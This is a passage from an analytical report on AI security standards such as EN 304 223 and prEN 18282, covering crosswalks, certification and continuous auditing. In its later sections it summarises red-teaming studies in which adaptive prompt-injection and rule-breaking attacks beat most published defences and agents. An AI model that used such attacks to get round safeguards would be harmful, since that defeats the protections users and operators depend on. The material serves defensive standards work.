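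There is better evidence that the frameworks supplied content for the formal documents, because the text can be traced. DSIT listed OWASP and MITRE publications alongside the principles that became EN 304 223, and OWASP contributed to both the international and the European standard on AI attacks. NIST is developing its overlays by matching attacks in its own taxonomy to its general controls.

Much of this material was available in 2023, but to turn it into a baseline, somebody still had to choose a few measures from a long list, write them as "shall" requirements and defend that choice against companies that would have to comply. The UK government did this for EN 304 223.

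## How are separate standards made to work together?

DSIT expected technical standards to bring interoperability. It probably meant rules compatible enough for the same compliance work to serve several markets, since it mentioned agreement on baselines in the same sentence. Interoperability can also mean that two systems exchange data, as when the insurer's claims assistant passes a draft payment to the payment software.

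A supplier that sells one model in Britain, Germany and the United States needs compatible rules, but so far it has to do much of the work of matching requirements across standards itself. Although the standards committees share some definitions and authors, a company can conform to EN 304 223 or prEN 18282 without following any other standard.

### Shared words

ISO and IEC wrote ISO/IEC 22989 so that committees could use the same basic AI terms, and for some terms this has worked. CEN and CENELEC take their definition of "inference" from it ("reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises"), and ETSI uses the same words. ETSI also maps its five phases, from secure design to secure end of life, to stages in ISO/IEC 22989, so a company that already files its records by the ISO stages can keep doing so.

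The two European texts nevertheless define "AI system" differently. ETSI defines it as an "engineered system that generates outputs", such as forecasts or decisions, for objectives that people set. CEN and CENELEC use the AI Act's definition because their standard has to support the Act. Under that definition, a system has some autonomy and "infers from the input it receives" how to generate its outputs.

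Suppose the insurer still has an old spreadsheet that recommends premiums using rules its staff wrote. ETSI's definition, read literally, covers the spreadsheet, but the AI Act's probably does not, because the Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. The insurer would have to work out which of its systems each standard covers before comparing any requirements.

A definition can also change when one committee borrows it from another. CEN and CENELEC took "data poisoning attack" from the enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 27090, reworded it slightly and added a note linking it to "data manipulation" in ISO/IEC 19761. But that standard is for measuring the size of software, and "data manipulation" there means ordinary processing. Anyone who matched the two standards by their terms would connect an attack with ordinary processing.

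### Citing another standard

A committee can avoid repeating a requirement by citing a standard that already contains it. If the citation is a normative reference, a company has to apply the cited text to conform. An informative reference is only background. In ETSI's documents, a dated reference means only the cited edition, while an undated one means the latest edition.

A dated normative reference may require companies to keep following an edition that its publisher has replaced. If the reference is undated, another organisation can change companies' duties by revising the cited standard, without a vote by the committee that cited it.

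ETSI put no normative references in EN 304 223, and CEN and CENELEC have done the same in prEN 18282, so a company can conform to either one without having to buy other standards. The drawback is that work a company has done under one does not count towards conforming to the other.

ETSI's standard lists 25 informative references, some of which were out of date when it was published in December 2025. It cites the 2023 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, although NIST had published a new edition nine months earlier. It also lists OWASP's AI Exchange without a date, so the background reading changes whenever OWASP edits the site.

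### Adopting the same text

European bodies can avoid contradicting an ISO/IEC standard by adopting its text as a European standard, which then carries the prefix "EN ISO/IEC". For example, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 27000* (2025), an overview of information security management, went out as an ISO, a European and a Slovenian draft.

European bodies do not appear to have adopted ISO/IEC 27090. The UK has adopted it directly, since the number of BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026) lacks the "EN" that marks a European standard. This creates no duty for other countries. Adopting ISO/IEC 27090 across Europe would spread advice, not requirements. An ISO standard may also fail to fit European law, which is why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to satisfy the AI Act.

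Rules on national adoption are stricter in Europe than elsewhere. If prEN 18282 becomes a European Standard, national bodies in 34 countries will have to adopt it "without any alteration", including those in the UK, Switzerland and Türkiye, which are outside the EU. A British company could then buy this standard, written for the EU's AI Act, as a British Standard, although meeting it would bring no legal benefit in Britain.

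The duty to withdraw national standards that conflict with a European Standard removes differences between countries, but not between European Standards. EN 304 223 and EN 18282, once finished, could therefore both appear in every national catalogue with different definitions of an AI system.

### Committees that share drafts

A liaison lets one committee or organisation see another's drafts and suggest changes before the wording is final. The working group behind prEN 18282 has a liaison with ISO on ISO/IEC 27090, according to van der Veer, who contributed OWASP's material to both. The definition of data poisoning is one visible result of this liaison.

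Liaison depends on a few people having the time. OWASP AI Exchange's *Connect with us* also lists van der Veer as lead author of ISO/IEC 5338, a standard on the life cycle of AI systems that ISO/IEC 27090 draws on. In July 2024 he asked OWASP's board to leave him out of a new project to coordinate OWASP's work with standards bodies, because he was already busy with both standards, about 50 experts at the AI Exchange and another OWASP project. Committees also don't have to accept a liaison partner's suggestions.

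MOSAIC, a newer group, aims to coordinate free guidance. OWASP, NIST, CoSAI, SANS and three other organisations formed it in April, according to SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026). They plan to tell each other what they are working on and to agree on definitions of "safety", "security" and "risk".

Members of the ITU attended MOSAIC's founding meeting, but ISO, ETSI, CEN and CENELEC are not among the founders. MOSAIC is therefore more likely to align the frameworks than the formal standards, at least at first. It could still affect the standards indirectly, since committees draw on the frameworks when writing them.

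### What a crosswalk can do

A crosswalk matches the requirements of one document to those of another. Anyone with access to the documents can write one, and no committee has to change its text. ISO and IEC also publish official guidance on this kind of matching, in a technical specification on using their standards within a cyber security framework. iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity — Guidance on using ISO and IEC standards in a cybersecurity framework* (2026) dates the specification to February.

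ETSI lists related publications under most of the principles in EN 304 223. These lists serve as a rough crosswalk, but they do not match publications to individual provisions. A member of the trade association techUK had suggested mapping specific actions to existing frameworks, according to techUK's *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024).

The most useful part of a crosswalk is often its notes on gaps, which a table that matched only the titles of controls would miss. OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* has many such notes. For example, it rates the ISO/IEC 27002 control on separating development systems from live ones as only a partial match for AI, because developers train models on real data, which often puts sensitive data in the development system. It also finds that the ISO controls on suppliers cover AI supply chains except for the origin of data.

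Crosswalks also need maintenance. OWASP's supply chain entry still lists ETSI's early report on the subject but not EN 304 223. MOSAIC may help, because OWASP has given it a shared taxonomy, built on the open-source tool OpenCRE, that links terms and controls across documents.

### A worked example: where did the training data come from?

Suppose the insurer trained its tool for pricing health insurance on its own claims records, data from brokers and public health statistics. The tool is high-risk under the AI Act, so both European texts are relevant. If the insurer also has American customers who expect it to use NIST's controls, it has four documents to compare.

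| Document | On the origin of training data | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223, public data | Developers "shall document how they obtained the public training data", its origin and its use in the model | Requirement |
| EN 304 223, details for public data | Records "should include at a minimum the source of the data", plus the date and time of collection | Recommendation |
| EN 304 223, all training data | Documentation should include "the sources of training data", including data for fine-tuning and feedback from operation | Recommendation |
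| prEN 18282 | Sections on preventing data poisoning and on documenting technical measures; the free sample gives only their headings | Requirements, if a company claims conformity |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | About a page of advice on each threat, including data poisoning | Guidance |
| NIST SP 800-53, control SR-4 | "Document, monitor, and maintain valid provenance" of systems, components and data that the organisation chooses | Requirement, if the organisation selects the control |

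Provenance is the history of where something came from and who has handled it. NIST's provenance control, SR-4, has the broadest wording, since it can cover private data, software and hardware as well as public data. But the organisation applying it decides what to include. NIST also leaves SR-4 out of all its standard sets of controls, even the one for high-impact systems, so an American customer who asks only for a standard set will not get SR-4.

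prEN 18282 may add little on the origin of data. The AI Act covers that subject in Article 10, on data governance, and CEN and CENELEC state that their security standard does not replace data governance requirements. The insurer will therefore have to read another standard, or the Act itself, to find everything it must record.

Even so, it could keep one evidence file for all four documents. For each dataset, the file would contain:

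- its name and version, and the versions of the pricing tool that learned from it
- the source, such as a web address or the name of a broker
- how and when the insurer obtained it
- a cryptographic hash of the data as received
- who labelled or changed it, and when
- checks for poisoning, with their results

| Document | What the file would cover | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | The requirement on public data and the recommended details about sources | The rest of the audit trail, such as changes to models |
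| prEN 18282 | Evidence for some measures against poisoning | Analysis of threats and risks, reasons for choosing the measures, and tests of resistance to poisoning |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Probably some of its advice | Nothing that the insurer could fail to meet |
| NIST SR-4 | Documented provenance of the data | Provenance of any other components the insurer selects, and monitoring |

The file goes beyond EN 304 223 by including a hash of what the developer downloaded. For public data, ETSI recommends recording at least a source and a time, but a web page can change. OWASP gives the example of LAION-400M, a dataset of links to images rather than the images themselves. Whoever controls one of those addresses can replace the image after the dataset's creators have checked it. If a developer hears that a page was poisoned, a web address shows only that the training data included the page. The hash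 can show whether the developer downloaded the poisoned version.

The insurer also has to keep the file up to date. OWASP suggests updating such records when a developer adds training data, releases a major version or is about to deploy the system. These updates would partly meet NIST's monitoring requirement.

The records can still be false. A broker could invent a source, and the insurer's hash would prove only that the data had not changed since delivery. For the claims assistant, the insurer would also depend on the developer of the model it bought, who may have used data that one company collected and another labelled. OWASP warns that full traceability may be difficult in supply chains like this.

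Companies disagree about whether such records are worth the effort. One techUK member called the documentation provisions in DSIT's draft too burdensome, while at least one other considered detailed records of data sources critical. A crosswalk reduces the effort because a company has to compile the records only once, but it does not settle the disagreement.

### The precedent of consumer devices

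Internet-connected cameras, toys and other household devices have been through much of this process. The UK published its voluntary code for these devices in October 2018. ETSI turned it into a technical specification, TS 103 645, in February 2019 and a European Standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. The UK made three of the measures compulsory from April 2024. Manufacturers may not use universal default passwords, and they must tell customers how to report security problems and how long they will provide security updates.

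Singapore launched a security label for such devices in October 2020, drawing on the same European Standard. It has since agreed on mutual recognition with Finland, Germany and South Korea. Under these agreements, each country's authority accepts the other's label in place of its own checks, so the maker of a camera with a Finnish label can obtain the Singaporean one without repeating the tests.

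The countries also had to decide which levels of their labels were equivalent. Singapore's label has four levels, and the country treats a Finnish label as equal to the third and a German one as equal to the second. A shared standard made these agreements easier, but the authorities still had to compare how strictly each of them checked products.

AI has followed the first part of this path faster than devices did, going from a finished code of practice to a European Standard in about ten months, compared with 20. The UK and ETSI again produced a free text that any country can use. Lawmakers could also again make only a few exact measures compulsory. Good candidates in EN 304 223 would be a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities and a record of where public training data came from, because an outsider can check whether they exist.

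Mutual recognition of security labels will be harder for AI systems than for consumer devices such as cameras. A camera sold in Singapore is usually the same product as one sold in Finland, and a tester can see whether it has a default password. An AI system can behave differently for each customer, depending on its prompts, data and connected tools, and the developer may replace the model after the test. A label might therefore describe only the configuration tested, as it was on that date. EN 304 223 also splits responsibility for security among developers, operators and data custodians, whereas a camera's maker controls most of its security. No AI security label based on EN 304 223 appears to exist yet for other countries to recognise.

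The device standard also did not become the EU's legal standard. CEN and CENELEC instead wrote a new series, EN 18031, to support security rules for radio equipment. The same thing is now happening with EN 304 223 and prEN 18282, so early success at ETSI does not guarantee that Europe will end up with a single text.

The law was also slow to arrive. techUK puts the time from voluntary action to regulation at about eight years. It was five and a half years if counted only from the published code. At that pace, a British law based on the AI code would take effect in the summer of 2030.

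### Should everyone share one baseline?

There are serious objections to setting one baseline for everyone, and techUK's members raised several of them. A single baseline still looks attractive because aligning separate standards is so laborious.

A shared baseline may settle at the lowest level that everyone will accept. DSIT dropped the requirement for safeguards outside the model after a consultation run by the UK government alone. A text that also needed agreement from the US, China and the EU might lose more requirements and would probably take longer to finish.

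A baseline is a minimum that anyone can add to, so the EU can require tests for high-risk systems and China can keep its numerical pass marks. However, buyers may treat the minimum as sufficient. One techUK member warned against "tick box" compliance and wanted checks to continue throughout a model's life.

Another objection is that baselines favour large firms, which can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. techUK noted that even large companies with their own policy teams had struggled to respond to all the government's proposals. It also described ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's standards as "absolutely required by the market", so a new baseline would be extra work for firms that already follow them.

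However, separate standards cost small firms even more, because each new market brings another document to read and another set of evidence to compile. One baseline would help them if customers accepted it in place of some existing paperwork. If customers demand it on top of that paperwork, techUK is right. A good crosswalk lets a firm with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate show what it has already done and add only what is missing.

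The most technical objection is that a baseline can lock in immature practice. DSIT's draft would have required operators to be able to restore a known good state after an attack. One techUK member pointed out that an older version may be vulnerable to newer attacks, so an attacker might force a rollback. Another objected to logging inputs and outputs for models that run on a customer's own phone, because this could collect private data that would otherwise never leave the device. Both measures are sensible for the insurer's assistant but could do harm elsewhere, and a single worldwide baseline would spread the same mistake to everyone.

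Committees can reduce this risk by requiring a result and leaving the method open. For example, they could require an operator to recover safely from an attack without specifying that it must go back to an older model. They could also set a date for reviewing the text, which ETSI did not do in EN 304 223. techUK suggested going further and letting developers use their own risk assessments to decide how the code applies to each product. That would avoid requirements that don't suit a product, but buyers could no longer tell which measures a product has, as a baseline should allow them to.

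These objections count more against a long shared baseline than a short one. A bank and a toymaker can both use a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, an inventory of models and data, a record of where the data came from, and permissions limited to what the system needs. None of these depends on unsettled research. Countries could agree on them and keep separate standards for testing and for high-risk uses, where practice is still changing and more than one approach is useful.

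## Can anyone check that an AI system meets a baseline, and does meeting it help?

An assessor can check some provisions of EN 304 223 in minutes, but there is no agreed way to check the provision on resisting attacks. Nobody appears to have measured whether systems that meet the standard come to less harm than others.

### What makes a provision checkable

In the blog post *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, Hall, a DSIT official, promised that the standard would contain "clear, testable requirements". Some of the requirements are clear and testable. For example, developers who share model components with others must release cryptographic hashes for them. An assessor can download a component, compute its hash and compare it with the published one. Any two assessors will get the same answer, because the provision specifies who must act and what they must produce.

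The hash check would not detect a tampered file if an attacker took over the developer's download page and replaced the hash too. A digital signature made with a key kept elsewhere would reveal the tampering, but ETSI does not require one. A developer that offers its model only through an API releases no components for users to check against a hash.

The duty to design systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks" is at the other extreme, with no pass mark. To test the insurer's claims assistant against it, an assessor would have to decide what counts as a successful attack, what the attacker knows, how many letters the attacker may send and how many successes are too many. One assessor might send 20 letters containing well-known tricks and pass the assistant, while another might spend a month testing it and fail it, without either misreading the provision.

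Most of the other requirements fall somewhere between these two.

| The company must | An assessor can establish | Open to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Release hashes of model components | Whether they exist and match | Which files count as components |
| Publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities | Whether it is public | Whether anyone acts on the reports |
| Log system and user actions | Whether a trial action appears in the log | How much detail is enough |
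| Limit the system's permissions | What the permissions are | Which ones the system needs |
| Test the system before release | Whether tests took place | Whether the tests were any good |
| Design the system to withstand attacks | Whether particular attacks succeeded | Which attacks to try, how often, and the pass mark |

*A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) puts standards, which state requirements, in a separate layer from assessment procedures, which describe how to test them. One of its examples, IEEE 3129-2023, sets out tests for the robustness of image recognition services. That standard can be specific because it covers one type of system. EN 304 223 covers every type, so a procedure for its provision on attacks would need different tests for a claims assistant and an image classifier.

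### The missing assessment document

ETSI has planned such a procedure. EN 304 223, published in December 2025, refers readers to TS 104 216 for guidance on evaluating AI systems against its provisions. In January 2026, techUK reported that TS 104 216 was still in development. ETSI's *A world first* (2026), an article from May, does not list it among the standard's companion documents. *TC SAI*, the ETSI committee's web page, showed four other documents in July. Both lists may be incomplete, but ETSI does not appear to have published the specification by early December 2026.

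EN 304 223 cites TS 104 216 only as background. Even after TS 104 216 is published, a company could claim to meet EN 304 223 without using it, unless a customer or certification scheme required its use.

ETSI's standard for consumer devices suggests how an AI baseline might be checked. Its companion, TS 103 701, sets out how to assess products against the baseline, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* explains. The manufacturer first declares which provisions the device meets and how. The assessor then checks on paper whether the described design would satisfy each provision, and tests whether the device works as described. For passwords, the assessor reads how the factory generates them and then examines a real device. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security says the specification makes test results comparable.

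The same method would suit the provision on hashes. The paper check would also work for the provision on attacks, because an assessor can read which attacks a developer considered and what it did about them. The practical test would need an agreed set of attacks and a pass mark. According to a summary in *Certification and evaluation*, a list from the Cypriot research centre KIOS, an earlier ETSI report on security testing discusses how testers reach a pass or fail verdict and when they may stop. The ETSI report sets no binding threshold.

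TS 103 701 came out in August 2021, 14 months after the device standard. If TS 104 216 took as long, it would appear in February 2027.

### Why a certificate goes out of date

A certificate covers a system only as the assessor tested it. Within months, the insurer's assistant may have a new model, a rewritten system prompt or access to another database.

Security can also get worse without any change to the system. An assistant that passed its tests in March may be easy to fool in July because somebody has published a new attack. Ordinary software has this problem too, but its developers can usually fix the particular flaw. Retraining a model to resist one attack may change how it responds to others, so the earlier test results become weak evidence of its security.

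ETSI only recommends new security tests after a major update, and it does not say what makes an update major. In *A view from ETSI TC SAI*, Cadzow warned that verifying the integrity of AI systems would not be straightforward because "the data is always changing".

The EU AI Act is stricter. A provider must repeat the conformity assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Without this exception, every retraining could restart the procedure, but somebody must judge in advance which changes will be harmless. When an outside body issues a certificate under the Act, it can be valid for up to four or five years, depending on the type of system.

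A simple improvement would be for the certificate to list the model's hash, the version of the system prompt and the tools the system can use. A buyer could then quickly check whether the certificate still matched the system. The list would not show whether the system resists new attacks, so someone would still have to retest it against those.

### Continuous auditing, step by step

ETSI also proposes checking AI systems continuously. In January 2026, its testing committee published TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). In the announcement, ETSI (2026) argued that one-time audits were no longer sufficient for systems that change through updates and retraining.

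The method covers quality, safety and transparency as well as security, and it can use requirements from any law, standard, company policy or customer. The table applies the method to one requirement, that the insurer's assistant must not reveal one customer's details to another. The figures are illustrative.

| Step | What happens | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| A0. Scoping | The organisation lists the requirements that apply | The list includes the rule on customers' details |
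| A1. Operationalisation | It assesses the risks and turns each requirement into a measurement with a threshold | Send 500 test letters a night; no reply may contain another customer's details |
| A2. Gathering evidence | Software collects measurements, logs and samples | The replies go into a store that staff cannot edit |
| A3. Analysis | Software compares the results with the thresholds | Two replies contain details of someone else's claim |
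| A4. Reporting | The conformity status changes and a report goes out | The status becomes "does not conform" |
| A5. Follow-up | The organisation fixes the problem and the next cycle checks the fix | The insurer removes the old letters from the training set, retrains the model and repeats the test |

Interested parties review and approve the measurement plan from step A1 at the start, and again only after significant changes to the system or its requirements. Steps A2 to A5 then repeat. A new cycle can start on a schedule, after an update, or in response to an event such as a drop in performance or a security anomaly.

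A provider may use the results to record its own conformity, or it may give an outside assessor access to the report and the evidence. A certification body can also connect its own software to the provider's evidence. It could then automatically renew or revoke what ETSI calls a "living certificate". The provider would be liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for assessing it correctly.

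This approach suits provisions with a clear answer. Software could confirm every night that the assistant's model still has the approved hash, that its permissions have not grown and that its logs are being written. These checks need few resources and would catch a careless change within a day, whereas an annual audit might miss it for months.

The method does much less for the provision on attacks. ETSI has the organisation under audit lead step A1, so the insurer would propose its own threshold. Reviewers can object, but the method doesn't specify what threshold is right. It also assumes that requirements can be interpreted consistently and turned into measurements for any type of AI system, which nobody has managed for resistance to attack. And if the insurer sends the same 500 letters every night, its engineers will end up tuning the assistant to those letters, so good results may not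 show that it can resist other attacks.

Small firms may struggle to use continuous assessment at all, because they would need automated monitoring, named owners for each system's risks, and staff who understand both auditing and AI. ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act does not require continuous assessment, but it expects future harmonised standards to require it.

*CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes that, for companies certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a separate diagnosis of the AI system's security should accompany the auditor's finding about the management system, which would stay as it is. A buyer could then see when a supplier's processes conform but its product has weak security. The method is meant for AI that controls physical equipment. The paper applies it retrospectively to an incident involving a Cruise robotaxi, which is an easy test because it was already known what had gone wrong.

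### Who would do the checking

An assessment is useful only if the assessor is competent and independent. Accreditation is meant to ensure this by having an official body examine assessors and confirm that they can do a particular job.

Most high-risk uses listed in the AI Act involve no outside assessor. An insurer, for example, would check its own health insurance pricing tool and sign its own declaration. The main exception is biometric systems, but even their providers can choose to assess their own systems if they fully apply harmonised standards.

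For AI in regulated products, the Act mostly relies on the procedures in existing product laws. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, argue that the resulting risk classification does not adequately consider risks specific to AI. They also question whether several of the procedures are suitable for assessing AI systems. A mismatch could arise because product laws often decide whether a manufacturer needs an outside assessor based on how badly the product could injure someone, which has little to do with how easily an attacker could manipulate the model inside it. Also, a procedure in which an assessor examines one specimen works best if later ones are identical.

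The article carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of DAkkS, Germany's accreditation body. Accreditation bodies have a stake in how much outside assessment the law requires, but the criticism could still be right.

Providers also lack a common method in the meantime. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a *Conformity assessment guideline* for use until the harmonised standards are approved, but it is not binding. A CEN and CENELEC technical report, listed by iTeh Standards as *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, reviews current assessment practice and its gaps, including the difficulties that AI adds, but it does not accredit anyone.

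Nobody appears to have published a count of people qualified to test AI systems against attack. There is no agreed qualification on which to base a count, and EN 304 223 does not specify one for the independent testers it recommends. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) has sections on the challenges facing a trusted market for independent AI assurance and on possible government interventions, so the UK government evidently did not expect the market to resolve those challenges without help.

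Skill matters more when testing an AI system by attacking it than in most audits, because a mediocre attacker will miss weaknesses and make a weak system look strong, while even a mediocre auditor can find out whether a policy exists. An accreditation body could measure testers' skill by giving them several systems with known weaknesses and counting how many of the weaknesses they find. Laboratories in other fields already take similar proficiency tests.

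### How well defences hold up

Published defences perform much better in their developers' tests than against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined 12 recent defences against prompt injection and against attempts to make models break their rules. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. When the researchers tailored attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

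A public competition the same year tested complete agents. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, reported that participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break rules, and succeeded more than 60,000 times. Although only about 3% of attempts succeeded, most of the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts.

Both results can be true because attackers rarely stop after one attempt. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, an attacker with 50 tries would succeed at least once about 80% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the actual rate will be higher if the attacker learns from failures and lower if they repeat the same mistake.

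Both studies used models that are more than a year old, and newer ones may resist attacks better. But the gap between a fixed test and an adaptive one is a problem with the testing, so a better model does not remove it.

A pass mark such as "fewer than 1% of attacks succeed" would therefore mean very little by itself. To be useful, it would have to specify:

- what the attacker knows about the system and its defences
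- how many attempts, and how much time or money, the attacker gets
- what counts as success, such as a payment to an unknown account
- the date of the test, and when the result expires

An assessor needs a large test to show that attacks on an AI system rarely succeed. If the assessor makes 100 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the assessor would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes. The result would apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

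Bisconti and Galisai suggest that general standards define families of test methods and that standards for particular sectors set the thresholds, which fits these findings. Insurers could then agree on how many attack attempts a claims assistant should withstand without imposing the same number on a talking toy. The EU's draft prEN 18282 has separate clauses for testing against the main attacks, and these could supply some of the methods.

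Limits outside the model, such as the insurer's check on bank accounts, do not need a pass mark of this kind, because an assessor can test a fixed rule completely. When DSIT dropped the duty to provide such safeguards, it gave up one of the few protections against prompt injection that an assessor could have checked with confidence.

### What an older baseline achieved

The British certification scheme Cyber Essentials offers some evidence on whether baselines work. It covers firewalls, secure settings, security updates, access control and malware protection. Some requirements are exact, such as installing updates for serious vulnerabilities within 14 days. At the basic level, a firm answers a questionnaire, which a certification body reviews. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the firm's systems.

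*Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015) assessed the scheme's controls against 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet with widely available tools, and concluded that the controls would fully or partly mitigate nearly all of them. This is good evidence that the controls work when a firm has them in place, but it doesn't establish whether certified firms keep them in place or whether attackers switch to something else.

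The UK government also cites a figure that organisations with Cyber Essentials make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. The scheme almost certainly did not cause all of that difference. Firms that volunteer for a security certificate probably care more about security to begin with, and would have had fewer incidents even without it. Small British firms that certify can also receive insurance as part of the scheme, so the certified group may include many firms with little for an attacker to steal and little to claim for.

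Other biases could work in the opposite direction. Some firms certify because they have just had a breach or because they handle sensitive government data, and both kinds of firm may face more attacks than average. A certified firm may also notice incidents that others miss. These effects are unlikely to cancel out a difference as large as 92%, so my guess is that Cyber Essentials reduces harm, but by less than that.

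It is doubtful how far the evidence from Cyber Essentials applies to AI. Cyber Essentials has a few exact measures against common attacks that the industry understands well. EN 304 223 has far more provisions, many of them about documents and processes, and the attacks it addresses are still changing. The evidence supports the parts of EN 304 223 that resemble Cyber Essentials, such as limiting permissions, but is of very little help in judging whether a threat analysis makes a language model safer.

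### The study nobody has done

There appear to be no figures on how many organisations use EN 304 223 or what effects it has had. In January 2026 techUK reported that DSIT wanted to raise awareness of the standard and broaden its adoption. Hall named training, workshops and conformity assessment as ways to do so. ETSI has said that the document's status as a European Standard means "lower compliance costs" for businesses, but gave no data.

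The lack of results is not surprising a year after publication, and without an assessment method it is hard even to tell which firms comply. Simply comparing firms that adopt the standard with firms that don't would also have the same selection problem as with Cyber Essentials.

A randomised trial could test whether meeting the standard improves security. DSIT could invite firms that use AI to apply for free help in meeting it, choose half of the applicants at random and offer the others the same help a year later. Both groups would have been keen enough to apply, so any later difference between them would come from the help or from chance.

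A trial that measured the obvious outcome, the number of successful attacks, would have to be large. Suppose 5% of firms suffer an attack on their AI systems in a year and the baseline halves that. The trial would need about 900 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only half of the firms offered help adopted the measures, it would need about 4,200 in each group. Firms would also have to report incidents consistently. ETSI's committee has published a common format for AI incidents, which could help, but firms with better logs would still find more to report.

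A smaller trial could use staged attacks instead. Skilled testers would each get the same time and budget to make a firm's AI system do something harmful, without knowing which firms had received help. If they succeeded against 80% of the systems in one group and 60% in the other, about 80 firms per group would be enough to detect the difference. Such a trial would measure security rather than harm, and its results would become outdated as attacks improved, but it could be finished in little more than a year. If the testers also recorded which measures each firm had in place and which ones stopped them, ETSI would have some evidence about which recommendations to turn into requirements.
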